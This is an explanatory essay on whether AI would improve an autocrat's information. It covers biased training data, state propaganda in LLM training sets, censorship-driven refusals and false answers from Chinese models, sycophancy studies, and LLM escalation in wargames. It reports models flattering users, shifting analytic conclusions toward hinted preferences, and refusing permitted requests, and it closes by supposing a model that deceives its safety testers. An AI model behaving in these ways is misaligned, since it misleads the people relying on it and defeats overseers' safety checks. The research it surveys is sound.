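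Suppose, using invented figures, that every county reports 50% more wheat than it harvests, and the ruler orders a model that estimates harvests from satellite images. The images show how green the fields are on a scale from 0 to 1. A county's true yield, in tonnes per hectare, is ten times its greenness, minus one, so a county at 0.5 harvests 4 tonnes per hectare. But the engineers have only the counties' past reports to train the model on, so it learns that a greenness of 0.5 means 6 tonnes.

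Then a drought lowers that county's greenness to 0.4 and its true yield to 3 tonnes. Its officials hide the drought and report 6 tonnes again. The model estimates 4.5 tonnes, a quarter less than the year before, so the ruler correctly learns that the harvest has fallen by a quarter. But the estimated total is still too high, so he may take grain that the county's people need to eat, as the Chinese state did during the Great Leap Forward.

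To correct the total, he needs some independent measurements from the ground. He could send inspectors from elsewhere to cut and weigh the wheat on 100 random plots in counties where the model estimates 6 tonnes. If yields vary from plot to plot with a standard deviation of 1.2 tonnes, the sample average will usually be within a quarter of a tonne of the true average. If the sample average is about 4 tonnes, he can cut all the model's estimates by a third. The satellite lets him use a small sample to correct estimates for the whole country, but he still needs the sample. Mao had sent away many of the statisticians who might have done the weighing.

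### "Spirals of Delusion"

*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace 2022), an article in Foreign Affairs, argues that AI may leave autocrats worse informed than before. A leader's ideology affects what officials ask a system to look for and how they read the results, which therefore tend to confirm his prejudices. For example, a model that learns from arrest records to identify dissidents will send the police to groups they already suspect. The police then make more arrests in those groups, which seem to confirm the model's predictions. Such bias also occurs in democracies, but the people it harms there can protest publicly.

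Officials also adapt to whatever the leader measures. Xi Jinping presented his campaign against rural poverty as a triumph of data and AI, but some officials had improved their figures by moving people from rural homes into city apartments. Xi later questioned the use of uniform numerical targets, so a ruler can sometimes notice the problem.

Farrell has since described the article's arguments as "plausibility claims" and pointed to a test by the political scientist Eddie Yang. Yang used 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media site, and a Chinese company's model for scoring how politically sensitive posts are. He found that AI learns poorly from people who already censor themselves, because they don't write the things they might say in a crisis. Adding more Weibo posts barely helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where China's censors had no control, improved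 accuracy significantly. *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang's paper, calls this the "authoritarian data problem": the more repression there is, the less useful information the data contain.

The argument is stronger for public opinion and the loyalty of officials than for harvests or tanks, because people can hide their opinions more easily than county officials can hide fields from a satellite.

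Even with good images, the ruler has to decide how large a gap between an official's report and the model's estimate counts as a lie. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) describes a similar "calibration dilemma" in systems that look for threats to a regime. If he investigates every county that reports 10% more than the estimate, he will accuse some honest officials whose fields the model misjudged. If he waits for a gap of 50%, he will miss many lies. Officials who learn the estimate in advance can avoid trouble by reporting the same number, which the ruler will then take as confirmation.

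### State media and censorship in language models

A ruler who consults a chatbot depends on the text it learned from. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of a public training dataset for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, shared long passages with these articles. That was about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. For some political leaders and institutions, the share reached almost 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so developers cannot remove this material by blocking those sites alone.

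Waight and colleagues then further trained Llama 2, an American model that had seen little Chinese text. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, it gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. Waight and colleagues also asked commercial American models the same questions in Chinese and English. Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI models can't hallucinate away Chinese censorship*, reports that GPT-4o's answer was more favourable in Chinese in 84% of comparisons. Even a Chinese official who uses an American model may therefore get a flattering picture of his own government.

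Chinese developers also restrict their models deliberately. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five foreign models refused more than 3% of the time. Models also gave false answers, which a user may not notice as readily as a refusal. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10% for the foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

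The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on less sensitive topics, and ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. Both facts suggest that government rules caused much of the difference, though Pan and Xu caution that their study cannot prove this. Most of the models they tested date from 2023.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with requests that differed only in the country they concerned. Chinese models refused requests about China more often than those about a foreign or fictional place. They resisted helping to organise even peaceful pro-government rallies, which fits earlier findings that Chinese censors worry most about collective action. But they also refused some simple criticism, which the state often tolerates because leaders can learn from it.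 Liu and colleagues suggest that developers err towards refusal because the authorities may punish them for allowing too much but not for blocking too much.

Some models made outside China have similar restrictions. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found very high refusal rates in Russian for Sber's GigaChat and YandexGPT. Osmonbekov describes a test by Meta's Oversight Board of ten models, most of them American. On average, the models refused 34% of requests to criticise the governments of countries with restrictive speech laws, and 14% of such requests about freer countries.

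### How often models yield to their users

AI sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when this makes its answers less accurate. One likely cause is that developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to favour answers that agree with them.

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, tested eight current models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. In each conversation, the user asked a neutral question, then insisted three times on a wrong answer or, if the question had no right answer, on one particular position. The table gives the share of conversations in which the model had adopted the user's position by the end.

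| Type of question | Model adopted the user's position |
|---|---|
| Established fact | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzle, one clue disproves the user | 6.4% |
| Logic puzzle, several clues needed | 29.7% |
| Quantity that nobody can know | 8.0% |
| Contested policy | 13.1% |
| Personal choice | 77.0% |

The averages hide large differences between models. On contested policy, Grok-4.3 conceded in 0.4% of conversations and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 51.4%. Emotional appeals and false arguments worked no better than plain repetition. Of the final concessions, 84% first appeared after the user's first push, so one remark from a ruler could be enough to distort the advice.

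A ruler cannot look up the answers to the hardest questions, such as whether a neighbouring people will fight an invader, so these questions resemble the difficult puzzles and contested policies more than the established facts. On the difficult puzzles, models gave way in 3.5% of conversations when they could reliably solve the puzzle and in 35.5% when they could not. Yang and colleagues also ran two of the models with maximum reasoning, and neither gave way on any puzzle or equation. Much apparent flattery therefore comes from not knowing the answer, and better models may do it less on questions whose answers they can work out.

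Better models may do worse on questions that require judgement. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) had models analyse datasets. The models that were most accurate under neutral instructions were generally more likely to change their conclusions when the instructions hinted at a preferred one. Analysts can often choose between several defensible methods, so a capable model has more ways to reach the answer the user wants.

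Findings differ on whether models defer to rank. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that they gave way to a user's opinion whatever expertise he claimed, but *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) found that they generally yielded more to experts. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) may explain the difference, because it found that labels such as "novice" had little effect, while titles that carry institutional authority, such as "board-certified physician", had more. If so, models might be especially unlikely to contradict a head of state, though results for a physician's title are limited evidence of that.

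One simple remedy is to ask an AI model a question instead of making a statement. In a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, reported by TechTarget, models showed almost no sycophancy in response to questions, but about 24 percentage points more when users put the same idea as a statement. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, found that telling six models not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired, while having them consider what they would answer under the opposite assumption reduced sycophancy almost to zero. Removing the tendency from inside a model is riskier. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that deleting a small set of the weights responsible also made models worse at accepting corrections from reliable sources.

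A sycophantic model can mislead people without saying anything false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule with help from a chatbot. An ordinary chatbot made them more confident but less likely to find the rule. People who saw examples chosen without regard to their guesses found it five times as often. But in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), which covered 30 kinds of decision and 1,500 participants, advice from a measurably sycophantic model still tended to improve people's judgement. A ruler whose ministers all agree with him might therefore gain something even from a flattering model.

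### Models in military crises

China's army wants to use AI for command decisions. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of the army's requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, covering uses such as command, intelligence and targeting. FPRI (2025), an American think tank, describes AI wargames and planning as China's substitute for combat experience. In June 2026 the army's newspaper, PLA Daily, called AI sycophancy a "severe threat", as Liu Zhen reported in the South China Morning Post.

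Tests of how models handle crises have produced mixed results. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early simulation in which models ran eight countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to war. All the models escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. The models in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) were much more cautious, choosing the most aggressive option only once in more than 700 decisions. But they usually took more risks when a question described possible losses rather than gains. A ruler who asks how to avoid losing influence over a neighbour may therefore get riskier advice than one who asks how to gain it.

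*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording a crisis, or rerunning the same simulation, changed a model's decisions. In most of these tests the models chose the actions themselves, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would respond to a leader who has already decided on war and wants help justifying it.

### What a ruler could repair

Flattery would be the easiest fault to reduce. The ruler could have his staff ask several models neutral questions and then ask each to argue the opposite case. He would have to keep his own opinion out of the conversation, much as Han Fei advised rulers to hide their wishes from ministers. Kwik (2025), in *Digital Yes-Men*, argues that armies should train users in this way because developers can never remove sycophancy completely.

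A ruler could also exempt his own system from censorship, just as Chinese leaders already read bulletins that ordinary citizens never see. Engineers can switch off a separate filter that the developer uses to block answers, but if the restrictions are in the model's weights, they would have to retrain the model or use another one. They would probably want an explicit order before letting the system discuss the ruler's unpopularity.

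Bad data would be the hardest to repair, because the ruler cannot order anyone to recover measurements that nobody took. He would need inspectors and statisticians, and he would have to protect them from the officials whose work they check. If he were willing to do that, he could improve his information a good deal without AI.

A ruler who consults an AI system would also depend on the people who build and tune it, and he can punish them if it gives him bad news. Suppose they show him two versions, one that predicts his offensive will fail and one that is more hopeful. As in the yes-man model, he would be judging the forecasts before anyone could know which was right. If he prefers the hopeful version, they will install it without being ordered to flatter him. If they train the system on his ratings of its answers, it will learn his opinions directly.

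### Warnings about AI itself

An AI adviser could probably give a ruler a fair summary of published research on the dangers of AI. Models rarely abandon established facts, and China does not forbid the subject. A warning about a particular Chinese model would be harder to get. Pan and Xu note that China's rules prohibit generated content that harms the nation's image, and a cautious developer might apply this rule to an accident at a state laboratory. The adviser also could not report an accident if the laboratory kept no record of it.

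It is hard to check whether a new model might escape human control, so an AI adviser might simply agree with the ruler about the risk. If he begins by saying that foreign warnings about this risk are a trick to slow his country down, a sycophantic model may give him reasons to believe it. Consulting five models would help less than it seems if they were all trained on similar text and similar ratings.

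The adviser might also be the model whose safety is in question, or come from the same laboratory. The laboratory would then be judging its own product, as the RBMK reactor's designers did. The ruler would learn almost nothing from the model's assurance that it was safe, because a model that was deceiving its testers would give the same assurance.
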